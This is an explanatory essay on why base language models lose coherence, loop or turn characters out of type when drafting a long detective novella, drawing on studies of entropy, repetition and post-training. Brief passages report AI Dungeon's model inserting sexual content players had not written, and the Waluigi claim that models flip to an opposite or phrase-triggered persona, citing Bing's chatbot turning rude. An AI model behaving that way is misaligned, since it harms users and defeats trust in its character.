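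$$q \approx C_{\alpha}\, m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1.5, ten times as much training data cuts $q$ by a little over half. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger collection of text always brings in new words that appear only once. Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ for their three collections, calculated the exponent from it, and compared that with how the gap between entropy and log loss changed with model size.

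| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even at the newer families' exponent of −0.13, making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap on prose by only 26%, compared with 55% on code at −0.35. Shrinking the gap tenfold at an exponent of −0.10 would take ten billion times as much data. Moving the novella from a 7-billion-parameter base model to a 70-billion-parameter one should therefore improve the sentences but leave about the same tendency to lose coherence as the text gets longer.

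The agreement between prediction and measurement is encouraging but is based on only three collections of text, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory concerns the amount of training data, but the experiments varied model size, and the two don't necessarily increase together. Training details aren't public for three of the four model families, but Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers finished training on cleaner and less varied text. If so, the choice of training data matters more here than model size.

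### What it costs to bring entropy down

Cao and colleagues studied how people get long, coherent texts out of language models. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05. Entropy fell, and it matched log loss at about the same temperature for small and large models. But log loss on human text rose at every step.

That rise matters because log loss measures coverage. To score well, a model has to give a reasonable probability to everything people write, including the odd choices. A cooler model gives less probability to those, so it can no longer easily produce some of the sentences a human novelist would. This is a serious drawback for a writer who chose a base model for its range.

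Instruction tuning had the same two effects in the Qwen2.5 models. The larger ones changed more, and the largest ended up with entropy below their log loss. Llama 3 was an exception, where tuning seemed to make the mismatch worse. The researchers suspect that the software split text into tokens incorrectly for those models, so this exception may disappear.

In principle there is a way to avoid the trade-off. Braverman and colleagues proved that a kind of temperature applied to whole texts, instead of to single tokens, would bring entropy into line without raising log loss. Nobody can compute it, since it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Cao and colleagues found an approximation that works one token at a time:

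$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\left\{(1+a)\log \hat p(y_t\mid y_{<t}) - a\,H_{\text{future}}(y_{\le t})\right\}$$

Here $H_{\text{future}}$ is the total entropy of everything the adjusted model would write after choosing the token $y_t$, and $a$ is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, but the first has a future entropy of 250 nats and the second has 260. With $a$ at 0.1, the second's probability is multiplied by $e^{-1}$ before renormalizing, so the split between them goes from even to 73% and 27%. Ordinary temperature could not separate these two tokens, since it depends only on their current probabilities.

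The proof assumes that someone can train predictors of future entropy that are accurate on new text. This would require a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, which Cao and colleagues call impractical. A writer can do something similar by hand by sampling several continuations, reading a little of each, and dropping any that become incoherent.

### When the choices narrow instead

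Another set of measurements seems to contradict all this. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of average entropy per step:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right)$$

If a model chose among $B$ equally likely tokens at each of $N$ steps, it could generate $B^N$ different texts. The branching factor is the value of $B$ that gives the same total uncertainty as the model's actual, uneven token probabilities. An average entropy of 2.3 nats per token corresponds to a branching factor of about 10.

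Researchers drew 50 samples per prompt from base and instruction-tuned models, mainly in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and computed the branching factor for every five tokens of output. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories of up to 1,024 tokens, and continuations of random strings. In most cases the branching factor fell smoothly as the text grew. It started much higher in base models than in instruction-tuned ones but fell in both, even after random strings, which give a model no plot or argument to follow.

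To find out why, Yang and colleagues ran a prefix-substitution experiment on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In ordinary runs, each model conditioned on its own output. In the altered runs, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of output with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue. They aligned the runs by position so that token 70 in one could be compared with token 70 in the other.

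The branching factor rose sharply at the point of substitution, then generally fell along much the same path as before as the model added tokens. The exception was a small instruction-tuned Qwen model whose branching factor was already so close to 1 that noise in the estimate could have distorted the curve. Yang and colleagues conclude that models narrow their own choices by conditioning on their own text, and that instruction tuning sets the starting level and speed of the narrowing but doesn't cause it.

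The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Base models narrowed too, so tuning can't be the sole cause. But the researchers say they changed only the source of the prefix, when they also changed its coherence, since a model's own text makes sense and random tokens don't. Any good predictor would be more uncertain after gibberish, whoever produced it. Replacing the model's 60 tokens with 60 tokens of a human story would have better tested whether self-written text has a special effect.

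The later fall in entropy also has a simpler explanation. If the mixture account from the previous section is roughly right, a model's predictions are at first spread across many kinds of document, and each token narrows the range a little. Entropy should then fall as the text grows, even if a person is writing it. This could explain much of the fall, but not a rise.

In another test, closer to what a writer might do, the researchers gave models a task, the current situation and a plan, then added one message of news. In one example, a warehouse robot is carrying a fragile package along a corridor, and the message reports either that all is well or that a cart blocks the way and the robot's grip is slipping. The branching factor of the next step was higher after the bad news, and the difference was largest in the less heavily tuned models. If stories work the same way, typing in an unexpected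 event, such as the discovery of a second body in the harbour, should widen the range of continuations the model generates.

### Why the two results differ

Both groups tested base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and both included stories of up to 1,024 tokens, so the models and lengths are unlikely to explain why one group found entropy rising and the other found it falling.

The most likely reason is truncation. Cao and colleagues sampled from their base models' full distribution. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and they computed entropy over only those tokens.

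Top-p sampling changes the result in two ways. First, it removes unlikely tokens from the measurement. If ten tokens have a 9% chance each and another 10,000 share the remaining 10%, the full distribution has an effective 28 choices and the truncated one has 10. Second, and more important, it keeps unlikely tokens out of the text. If the discarded part averages 3% of the probability, a sample of 1,000 tokens from the full distribution will contain about 30 that top-p would have excluded. If rare tokens are what derails a model, top-p sampling removes most of the cause, but the narrowing remains.

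That explanation is an inference from the two set-ups. Yang and colleagues chose a top-p of 0.9 as a mild setting and regard it as a fair approximation of the full distribution. If they are right, truncation shouldn't turn a rise in entropy into a fall, which counts against the explanation. But Cao and colleagues found that temperatures only slightly below 1 cancelled the excess entropy, so mild settings can have large effects. A direct test would run one base model on the same story openings at several top-p values between 0.8 and 1 and plot entropy against position for each.

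The amount of opening text may matter as well. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a model started with 128 tokens of a real document. Yang and colleagues often gave much less, since they supplied plots in steps of 25 words and news articles in steps of 15. With a short opening, a model starts out very uncertain, so its entropy has more room to fall. Entropy might well fall at first, as the context narrows what could come next, and rise later as errors build up. If so, the two groups measured different parts of the same curve.

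Cao and colleagues compared the model's entropy with its log loss on human text at the same position, so they could tell whether the entropy was too high. The other group had no such reference for its branching factor. A falling branching factor shows that the model is becoming more certain, but human stories may become more predictable too.

The main risk to the Pellow novella probably depends on the sampling settings. With the full distribution, the writer should watch for passages that lose their connection to the story. With strong truncation or a low temperature, she should watch for repetition loops and chapters that grow more and more alike.

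### Repetition loops

In the extreme case of narrowing, a model gets stuck in a loop and writes the same sentence again and again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, give an example from a 750-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia articles. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Asked to continue an article about a lunar crater, the model wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence. People rarely do this, and in the same collection of articles only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

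To study how loops form, Xu and colleagues fed the model a sentence repeated 100 times and tracked the probability of each token in each repetition. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. After a single earlier occurrence, the probability had already risen for more than 90% of tokens, and it kept rising with nearly every repetition until it levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was strongest for sentences that had a high probability to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it is especially prone to loops.

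Random sampling makes loops much harder to enter. Greedy decoding repeats a sentence whenever each of its tokens is the most likely next token, even if none has a probability above 30%. Random sampling repeats the sentence only if it happens to draw every one of those tokens. For a 20-token sentence, the chance of an exact repeat is about one in a million if each token has a probability of 50%. The chance rises to 12% if each token has a probability of 90%, and to 82% if each has a probability of 99%. A loop can therefore persist under plain sampling only once the token probabilities are very high.

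Top-p sampling behaves like plain sampling at first, but at 0.9 it has a trap. Once every token in the repeated sentence has a probability above 90%, each one fills the allowed 90% by itself, and the software discards all the alternatives. The loop then can't end unless someone stops it. (Some software offers a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used.)

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, ran similar tests on OPT and LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of a sentence in every model they tried. Even sentences of random tokens became nearly certain, although the effect on such sentences had been weaker in Xu and colleagues' smaller model. Yan and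 colleagues attributed the difference to the size of the models and their training data.

They then kept some tokens of each sentence fixed across repetitions and replaced the others with random ones. With two tokens fixed, the first made the second more likely, and this effect grew each time the pair appeared. The probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The number of tokens between them made little difference within these short sentences. The effect was stronger in larger models.

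This probably explains many verbal tics. If Pellow "said nothing" at the end of three exchanges in chapter one, the model becomes a little more likely to write those words after her name again. The novella might end up with sixty such exchanges, though no single passage would look like a loop.

The tendency seems to come from ordinary writing. Yan and colleagues counted words in an English Wikipedia collection of 5.7 billion tokens and found that the more often a word had appeared within a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to appear again. Names and technical terms recur this way in every article. A model that hadn't learned this tendency would have trouble consistently calling the detective Pellow, so a writer wouldn't want to remove it entirely.

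Copying may not be the only cause of loops. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared spontaneous loops with deliberately induced ones. For the spontaneous loops, Pythia models continued the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens, and 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. To induce loops, the researchers used prompts that contained only a looping phrase from the first set, written twice. Both kinds of prompt led to the same repeated text.

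The model was confident from the first cycle of the spontaneous loops, whereas in the induced loops its confidence started low and rose as copies accumulated. Mahaut and Franzon also examined attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two heads favoured the repeated text in both cases, but they peaked about two cycles later in the spontaneous loops, when the context first contained two copies. Other heads were active in only one of the two cases. Many heads pushed weakly towards repetition in the spontaneous loops, while a few pushed against it in the induced ones.

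The researchers conclude that something other than copying starts a spontaneous loop and that copying then joins in. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. They chose the natural prompts because those prompts led to loops, so the high confidence at the start partly results from that choice. Knowing what a head favours also doesn't prove that the loop would stop without that head. But the two-cycle delay is what one would expect if copying came second.

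If they are right, deleting the extra copies of a repeated sentence may not be enough. Doing so removes what the copying depends on, but whatever made the sentence so likely is still in the text, and the model may well start repeating it again. It seems safer to also cut the first occurrence and change the sentence before it.

### Beyond a few thousand tokens

All these experiments used short texts. Cao and colleagues stopped at 1,024 tokens, as did Yang and colleagues for stories. The prefix substitutions came at tokens 30 and 60. Mahaut and Franzon stopped at 300 tokens, and Xu and colleagues counted loops in continuations of 200 tokens. A novella of 20,000 tokens is about twenty times as long as the longest of these samples. The models whose entropy rose also date from 2023 and 2024.

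Extrapolating the entropy curves to longer texts doesn't help much, because the result depends on their shape, and over the first thousand tokens a straight line can look almost the same as the start of a curve that later flattens. Suppose a base model's entropy is 0.5 nats too high after 1,000 tokens. If the excess grows linearly, it will reach 10 nats after 20,000 tokens, which is close to pure noise. If it grows with the square root of length, as in the worst-case bound, it will reach 2.2 nats, enough to make fluent prose incoherent. If it levels off soon after 1,000 tokens, the last chapter will be only slightly more random than the second.

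The measurements also come from models writing alone. A writer who reads each 100-token passage and deletes the bad ones removes many errors before the model can build on them, so the novella isn't really a single run of 20,000 tokens. Anything she misses or lets pass can still build up, such as a slightly unusual word or the fourth time Pellow says nothing.

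## Why abrupt or out-of-character passages appear

When Pellow, who never raises her voice, screams at a witness in chapter six, the text alone doesn't show why. The software may have sampled an unlikely token, the model may have reproduced a scene common in detective novels, or something in the earlier chapters may have made a scream likely. The writer can usually find out which by sampling again.

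To test what causes a break, meaning an abrupt or out-of-character passage, a writer can go back to the last good sentence, generate 20 continuations and count how many break. She then changes one thing in the context and generates 20 more. Suppose eight of the first 20 break but only one of the second 20 does. If the change had no effect, a gap at least that wide would occur about 2% of the time, so the change probably mattered. A count of zero doesn't show that the problem is gone, because 20 samples can easily miss a rare break. Some software also shows the probability of each sampled token, which helps the writer find exactly where a break began.

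### An unlikely token

A rare token can leave a base model with little to guide its next prediction, as the previous section described. Suppose Pellow asks the harbourmaster's clerk where the pilot kept his tide tables, and the clerk begins, "In the". The likely next words are "drawer", "office" and "boat", but the software draws "cache", which had a probability of one in 5,000. A human author could still make the word fit the story. On web pages, though, "cache" mostly appears near words about computers, so the model continues with "directory", and within three lines the chapter has become instructions for installing a program.

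A low probability doesn't prove that a token caused the break. Plain sampling often draws unlikely tokens, and most do no harm. The writer can test "cache" by sampling several continuations from just before it and several from just after it. If "cache" caused the break, nearly all of the first group should be fine, while many of the second should break. If the second group is fine too, the cause is somewhere else.

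### A turn that people do write

Patient detectives in novels sometimes lose their temper, often once, late in the book, for effect. Suppose human authors write such outbursts in one interrogation out of 50. A model that matched human fiction perfectly would write them at the same rate, and a novella with 15 interrogations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one outburst. A larger model wouldn't help, since it would only match the human rate more closely.

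In this case no single token is very unlikely, and the scream appears again in a small but steady share of new samples. The story also continues sensibly afterwards, as the witness flinches, the constable looks at the floor, and Pellow apologizes. The passage is a break only because the writer had planned something different for Pellow.

Researchers have measured something similar for abusive language, which is common enough on the web to follow an innocent sentence. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early test, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, ranging from harmless to very toxic, and cut each in half. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of every first half, and an automatic classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. When the prompt was not toxic, each model had a chance of about 50% or more of producing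 at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance would mean that about 2.7% of single continuations were toxic. The models also produced toxic text with no prompt at all, and for every model the most toxic of 100 such samples scored above 0.5 on average.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a novelist. *GLaM* (2021), which later tested a Google model on the same prompts, reports that the human continuations of harmless prompts were also fairly toxic, because the way Gehman and colleagues picked sentences meant that a harmless first half could easily have a toxic second half. The classifier estimates whether people would find a text rude or disrespectful, so a suspect who swears at Pellow would count as toxic even if the scene needed it.

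The context had a large effect in both tests. The toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, although some continuations of harmless prompts were also toxic. One of the five models Gehman and colleagues tested was trained only on Wikipedia, but with a prompt it was about as toxic as the others. All these models are at least five years old. Comparable figures for recent base models are hard to find, and current rates may well differ.

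### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the small company Latitude, is a well-known example of a language model turning stories in unwanted directions. A player types an action, and the model continues the story. By early 2021 the game had more than a million players and ran on GPT-3. Accounts of what went wrong that spring often don't distinguish between the players' requests, the model's own additions and a filter's mistakes.

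Many players asked for sexual content. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that a security researcher found a way to read what players had typed and estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. Latitude discovered that some players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children.

But the model introduced such material as well. In Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, a reporter describes a first game, played with safe mode off, in which an adventure about a princess rescuing her kingdom quickly became extremely graphic. The article leaves out the game's text, so readers can't check whether the player or the model introduced the graphic content. Latitude's own later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, is better evidence. The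 company admits that its fine-tuning text (a smaller, chosen collection used for further training) contained unsafe material, and says that OpenAI's base model did too. The model put such content into the stories of players who hadn't written it, and Latitude banned some of those players for it.

In April 2021 Latitude began testing a filter to block sexual content involving minors, and the filter introduced errors of its own. According to Utah Business, a mention of an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. A player told Vice that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and stopped another character from hugging her children goodbye.

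The fine-tuning makes AI Dungeon a poor guide to how often an unmodified base model would produce such passages. In 2019 Nick Walton, the game's creator, fine-tuned its GPT-2 version on stories from ChooseYourStory, a site for amateur interactive fiction. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019* reports that writers from the site later noticed that their characters' names appeared suspiciously often in players' games. In August 2020 Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned people against using AI Dungeon to judge GPT-3. He wrote that Latitude had fine-tuned on a specific dataset and that GPT-2 still produced the first response to any custom prompt.

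In the mixture account, fine-tuning gives one kind of story a much higher prior, so a few ordinary lines may be enough to make the model produce it. If a fine-tuned model keeps producing the same names or scenes in unrelated stories, a writer can give the same context to the base model it was tuned from. If the names disappear, they probably came from the fine-tuning text.

### The Waluigi claim

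*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), a widely discussed forum post, offers another explanation for why characters turn into their opposites. Waluigi is Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. Nardo claims that getting a model to satisfy a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite from it. If that holds for prose, every reminder that Pellow is patient also makes it easier to get a violent Pellow from the model.

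The post's example is a dialogue in which Bob agrees that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and is lying to the authorities. A model that predicts text well should give some weight to both the possibility that Bob is sincere and the possibility that he is lying.

Nardo gives several reasons to expect this in general. Rules tend to appear in places where people break them, so a forum notice forbidding any discussion of pink elephants suggests that someone will soon discuss them. Fiction also likes to set a hero against a villain with the reverse traits. The last reason concerns information. It takes a lot of text to specify a character, but once that text exists, reversing a trait takes very little more. With the information needed to specify a character measured in bits, as $-\log_2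 p$, the claim is

$$-\log_2 p(\text{opposite}\mid\text{character established}) \;\ll\; -\log_2 p(\text{opposite})$$

For example, suppose one fictional detective in 1,000 is secretly violent, which corresponds to about 10 bits. If a page on Pellow's unnatural calm raises the probability to one in 30, about 5 bits remain.

In the post, Nardo also conjectured that such changes go only one way. A truly patient Pellow never screams, while a secretly violent one is calm most of the time. A single scream therefore rules out the patient Pellow, but a calm scene is consistent with either. Nardo concluded that a long enough text will eventually switch to the opposite character and not switch back, and cited transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and never became polite again.

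Readers soon found a mistake in the probabilities. Suppose a sincere character always says A, a pretender says A or B with equal chance, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds that the character is sincere, so after ten of them the probability that it is a pretender is 1 in 1,025. The chance of ever hearing a B is 50%, the same as the pretender's starting probability. In the same way, each calm scene is a little evidence that Pellow really is calm.

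Other readers defended the conjecture by pointing to the context window, but their argument depends heavily on the window's size. If the window holds only the last ten lines, the pretender's weight can never fall below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B is then at least 1 in 2,050 at every line, so a B is almost certain over 20,000 lines. If the window holds 100 lines, the weight could fall to about one in $10^{30}$, and the reversal would in practice never happen. Real models seem to discount repeated evidence, so their odds wouldn't become that extreme, but a reversal is still much less likely in a novella that fits in the window than this defence implies.

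In the same discussion, Nardo conceded that the reversals aren't inevitable and that a text can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. Nardo also suggested that the remaining pretenders might be characters who behave perfectly until a particular phrase sets them off. Calm scenes would be no evidence for or against such a character, so a longer text wouldn't raise the risk above the character's initial weight.

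A second post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, questions whether a trait has one exact opposite. The opposite of a patient detective could be a violent, hurried or lazy one. The post also argues that the information argument fails for simple traits. A base model's training data already describes plenty of unkind people, so asking for a kind character shouldn't make an unkind one easier to get. This objection doesn't refute the arguments about broken rules and villains.

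Very little of this has been tested directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect evidence against the broadest version of the claim. It found that telling a post-trained model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered its scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. However, these were short personality tests on assistants, and a reversal in fiction might need several chapters to build up. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a model as a combination of personas and derives a mechanism for the effect, but a formal derivation doesn't show that the effect occurs in real stories.

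Researchers could properly test Nardo's claim by extending an existing experiment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives base models a third-person description of a man called Alex, who is either devoted to human wellbeing or intent on causing suffering. The model then continues a text that begins "If Alex" and puts him in a situation, and a judge scores the continuation for the trait and for coherence. Researchers would need to add a version with no description of Alex's morals and use much longer continuations. If the claim is right, continuations about the good Alex should show more evil than those where his morals aren't described.

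A writer can test this on a small scale with Pellow. She writes one opening that doesn't mention Pellow's temper, one in which Pellow is patient in every scene, and one that includes the statement that Pellow has never raised her voice in her life. The third seems the most likely to lead to a continuation in which Pellow screams, because novelists often write that sort of sentence to set up an exception.

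### A change of document

A reader's review can interrupt an interrogation scene because stories and reviews share web pages. A chapter on a fan fiction site may have an author's note above it and comments below it, and the whole page can enter the training text as one document. Suppose Pellow closes her notebook and walks home along the harbour wall. The model could reasonably predict that the web page continues with "A/N: Thanks for reading! Next chapter on Friday", followed by a comment from someone who has guessed the murderer.

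The other kind of change occurs after the end-of-text token. Most software stops there, but if the writer has set it to continue, the model may start an unrelated document, such as a recipe. This happens because developers pack several documents into each training sequence. If documents average 800 tokens and a sequence holds 8,192, each sequence contains about ten unrelated documents. Under standard attention, a token in the tenth document can draw on all nine before it.

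Many developers now block this with a mask. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes such masks as typical. If $d(j)$ is the document that token $j$ belongs to, the set of tokens that position $i$ can use shrinks from the first set below to the second:

$$\{\,j : j \le i\,\} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \{\,j : j \le i,\; d(j)=d(i)\,\}$$

The mask is usually used to keep unrelated text from distracting the model. In *KORMo* (2025), a project to build an open Korean model, it raised the average benchmark score from 43.38% to 44.48%. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that it lowered loss on ordinary data. When neighbouring documents were related, such as news reports on one event, omitting the mask worked better. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that the mask caused a 4% slowdown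 with an efficient implementation and 52% with a standard one.

Almost all these results concern prediction or benchmark questions, but *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) also tests summarization, which requires the model to write. Adding the mask to ordinary packing reduced perplexity, the exponential of log loss, from 9.64 to 9.53, a drop in loss of about 0.011 nats per token. Reading comprehension rose from 46.71% to 47.92%. Summaries got slightly worse, falling from 12.16 to 11.79 on ROUGE-2, which scores how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference. This result doesn't show whether the mask affects sudden changes of document in a long story.

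A mask between documents can't do much about author's notes and comments, because they belong to the same document as the story. It also shouldn't greatly change how often the model ends a text, since the end-of-text token depends on the text before it with or without the mask. The mask should make a difference after that token. A model trained without it has learned to disregard the old document at that point, while a model trained with it never had the old document in view when starting a new one. If the model trained with the mask generates past the token, ordinary software leaves the whole novella visible, which never happened in training. The model might begin a recipe or return to Pellow, and none of these papers tested which.

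To diagnose such a break, the writer first checks the raw tokens. If they include the end-of-text token, she blocks it and samples again. If a review or an author's note still appears, she looks for and removes anything that may have made the text seem finished, such as a row of asterisks or a scene that ends too neatly. If the notes stop when the passage ends mid-conversation instead, the neat ending was probably the cause.

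### Signs of bad or machine-written fiction

Exaggerated praise for a character in the prompt can make the character's answers worse. Nardo's post compares Alice, whom the prompt describes as smart and honest, with Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. Nobody describes a real person that way, so the text about Jane is probably fiction, and probably bad fiction, in which geniuses make foolish mistakes whenever the plot needs them. Nardo therefore expects Jane to give more wrong answers than Alice. The post has no measurements to support this, but it follows from the mixture account if Nardo's description of bad fiction is right.

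Suppose the writer adds that Pellow has the finest mind in England and has never been wrong, and in the next chapter the model has her tell the clerk everything she knows and follow him alone into an unlit boathouse. A note at the top promising a prize-winning novel may not help because, by Nardo's argument, the note is just more text, and the model can treat it as another thing a bad author would write.

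Machine-written prose may cause similar trouble. Recent base models may have trained on other models' output, and for a model that has, a passage in an assistant's style is evidence that the source writes like an assistant. If a scene closes with "In the end, it had never been about the tide. It had been about trust.", the model could go on to offer to write the next chapter. A base model from before chatbots became common would be less likely to do this.

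A writer can test whether style is causing the foolish or assistant-like continuations by rewriting the suspect passage in plainer prose, keeping every event the same, and counting those continuations again. If they become rare, the style was responsible. The writer can also adapt janus's method of looking up the probabilities of authors' names by adding "First published in" after the passage and checking whether the likely next tokens name magazines and publishers or websites.

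### Facts that the model can't see or doesn't use

A character may contradict chapter one because chapter one is no longer in the context. According to 50 Years of Text Games, Latitude expanded the text that AI Dungeon sent to the model until it covered the last eight exchanges, and let players pin a few facts to include in every request. The model received nothing else from the story. One player told Vice that the game handled single scenes much better than an ongoing story.

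With a window of 8,192 tokens and passages of 100 tokens, the first sentences of the Pellow novella start to drop out of the window around passage 82. Later a constable remarks that the pilot went into the water at high tide. Every token in his sentence was likely, and the prose is fine, but the text that established the low tide, which the writer needs for her solution, was no longer in the window.

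She should therefore check the exact text that the software sent. If the low tide is missing, she can add a sentence about it and sample again. If it is there, she can type "Pellow knew that the pilot had drowned at" at the end of the context and check the probability that the next word is "low". At 95%, the model can use the fact, and the constable's remark was probably an unlucky sample or a mistake that a constable in a novel might make. At 50%, the fact has little influence in its current position. Moving it closer to the end and repeating the test shows whether distance is the problem.

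### Telling the causes apart

A break can have more than one cause, and leaving it in the text makes further breaks more likely. The tests work best when they start at the first odd sentence, because the model generates everything after it with that sentence in its context.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Text turns to nonsense or another subject after one strange word | An unlikely token | Sample from just before and just after the word; only the second group should often break |
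| Character acts out of type, but the scene stays coherent and others react | A turn that human fiction contains | Sample again; it returns at a low, steady rate, with no very unlikely token |
| Character reverses a trait that the text has stressed | Wording that prepares a reversal (the Waluigi claim, largely untested) | Compare openings that show the trait, announce it, or leave it out |
| Same names or scenes in unrelated stories | Fine-tuning text | Give the same context to the original base model |
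| Generation stops, or an unrelated text begins | End-of-text token | Inspect the raw tokens; forbid the token and sample again |
| Author's note, comments or review | A page that looks finished | Remove the closing line or divider; end in mid-scene |
| Clever character turns foolish; melodrama | Context that resembles bad fiction | Rewrite the passage plainly with the same events |
| Neat morals, or offers to continue | Context that resembles an assistant's prose | Rewrite the passage; try a base model from before chatbots |
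| Fluent text contradicts an early fact | Fact has left the window | Read the text that the software sent; restore the fact |
| Fluent text contradicts a fact still in the window | Fact has too little influence | Read the probability of the right word in a test sentence; move the fact closer |

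## Choosing between a base model and an instruction-tuned one

A writer who has cut three author's notes from a base model's draft of her novella may wonder whether an instruction-tuned model would be less trouble. She could tell it to have the clerk lie about the tide tables in the next scene, and it would probably do so. How much she would lose by switching depends on what she wants to control.

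### The range of continuations

Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens, was two to five times higher in base models than in their instruction-tuned versions. At the start of a response it could be ten times higher, at about 12 compared with 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion ways to begin and the tuned model about six.

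The gap was widest when models continued strings of random characters, and smallest in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the Llama families, post-training changed the branching factor far more than model size, generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. A writer who finds a tuned model monotonous therefore shouldn't expect much help from a larger tuned model.

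A base model is also more sensitive to the sampling settings because it has more tokens to choose from. Yang and colleagues tested this on MMLU-STEM, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in science and mathematics. Each model saw five worked examples and reasoned in writing before it answered. The cautious setting was a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.9, and the loosest was the full distribution at a temperature of 1.

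| Model | Accuracy, cautious setting | Accuracy, loosest setting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

Yang and colleagues say tuned models typically vary by less than 10%. This holds for the large tuned model and for a small one with extra training in long written reasoning, which lost just under 10%. But the ordinary 8-billion-parameter tuned model lost almost 20%, slightly more than the large base model. Size matters too, and a small tuned model may not produce steady output.

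An exam question has one right answer, so every departure from it counts as damage, whereas in a story some departures are the reason for using a base model. At the cautious setting, though, the difference in branching factor on these questions almost vanished, with 1.31 for the large base model and 1.28 for its tuned version. The gap is probably larger in fiction, because exam questions leave a model little to choose from.

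### Where the narrowing comes from

Post-training usually has several stages, and Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing after each. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) cut the branching factor by 42.3%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

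Models from another open project went from 4.05 to 2.35 with fine-tuning, and to about 2.17 with either of two kinds of preference training. A version of DPO that keeps collecting new preferences on the model's current output preserved more of the range. The effect therefore depends on the training recipe, and a model with only supervised fine-tuning may already be far from its base.

Preference training narrows a model for a reason that is visible in its mathematics. The usual aim is to raise a reward, which is a score for how much people like a response, without moving too far from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal solution:

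$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ lets training move the model further. Suppose Pellow's interview with the clerk can end in an apology or in a sullen silence. The starting model gives the two endings equal probability, but raters like the apology a little more. If $\beta$ times the difference in reward is 1, the apology gets 73% of the probability. At 3 it gets 95%, and at 5 it gets 99.3%. Increasing $\beta$ alone can therefore turn a slight preference into near certainty. Real training only approximates this solution.

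Some researchers think instruction tuning makes mostly superficial changes to a model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked about 78% of the tokens first and 92% in its top three. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. The researchers then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with three example questions and answers. With no further training, this prompt gets a base model to respond much like an assistant.

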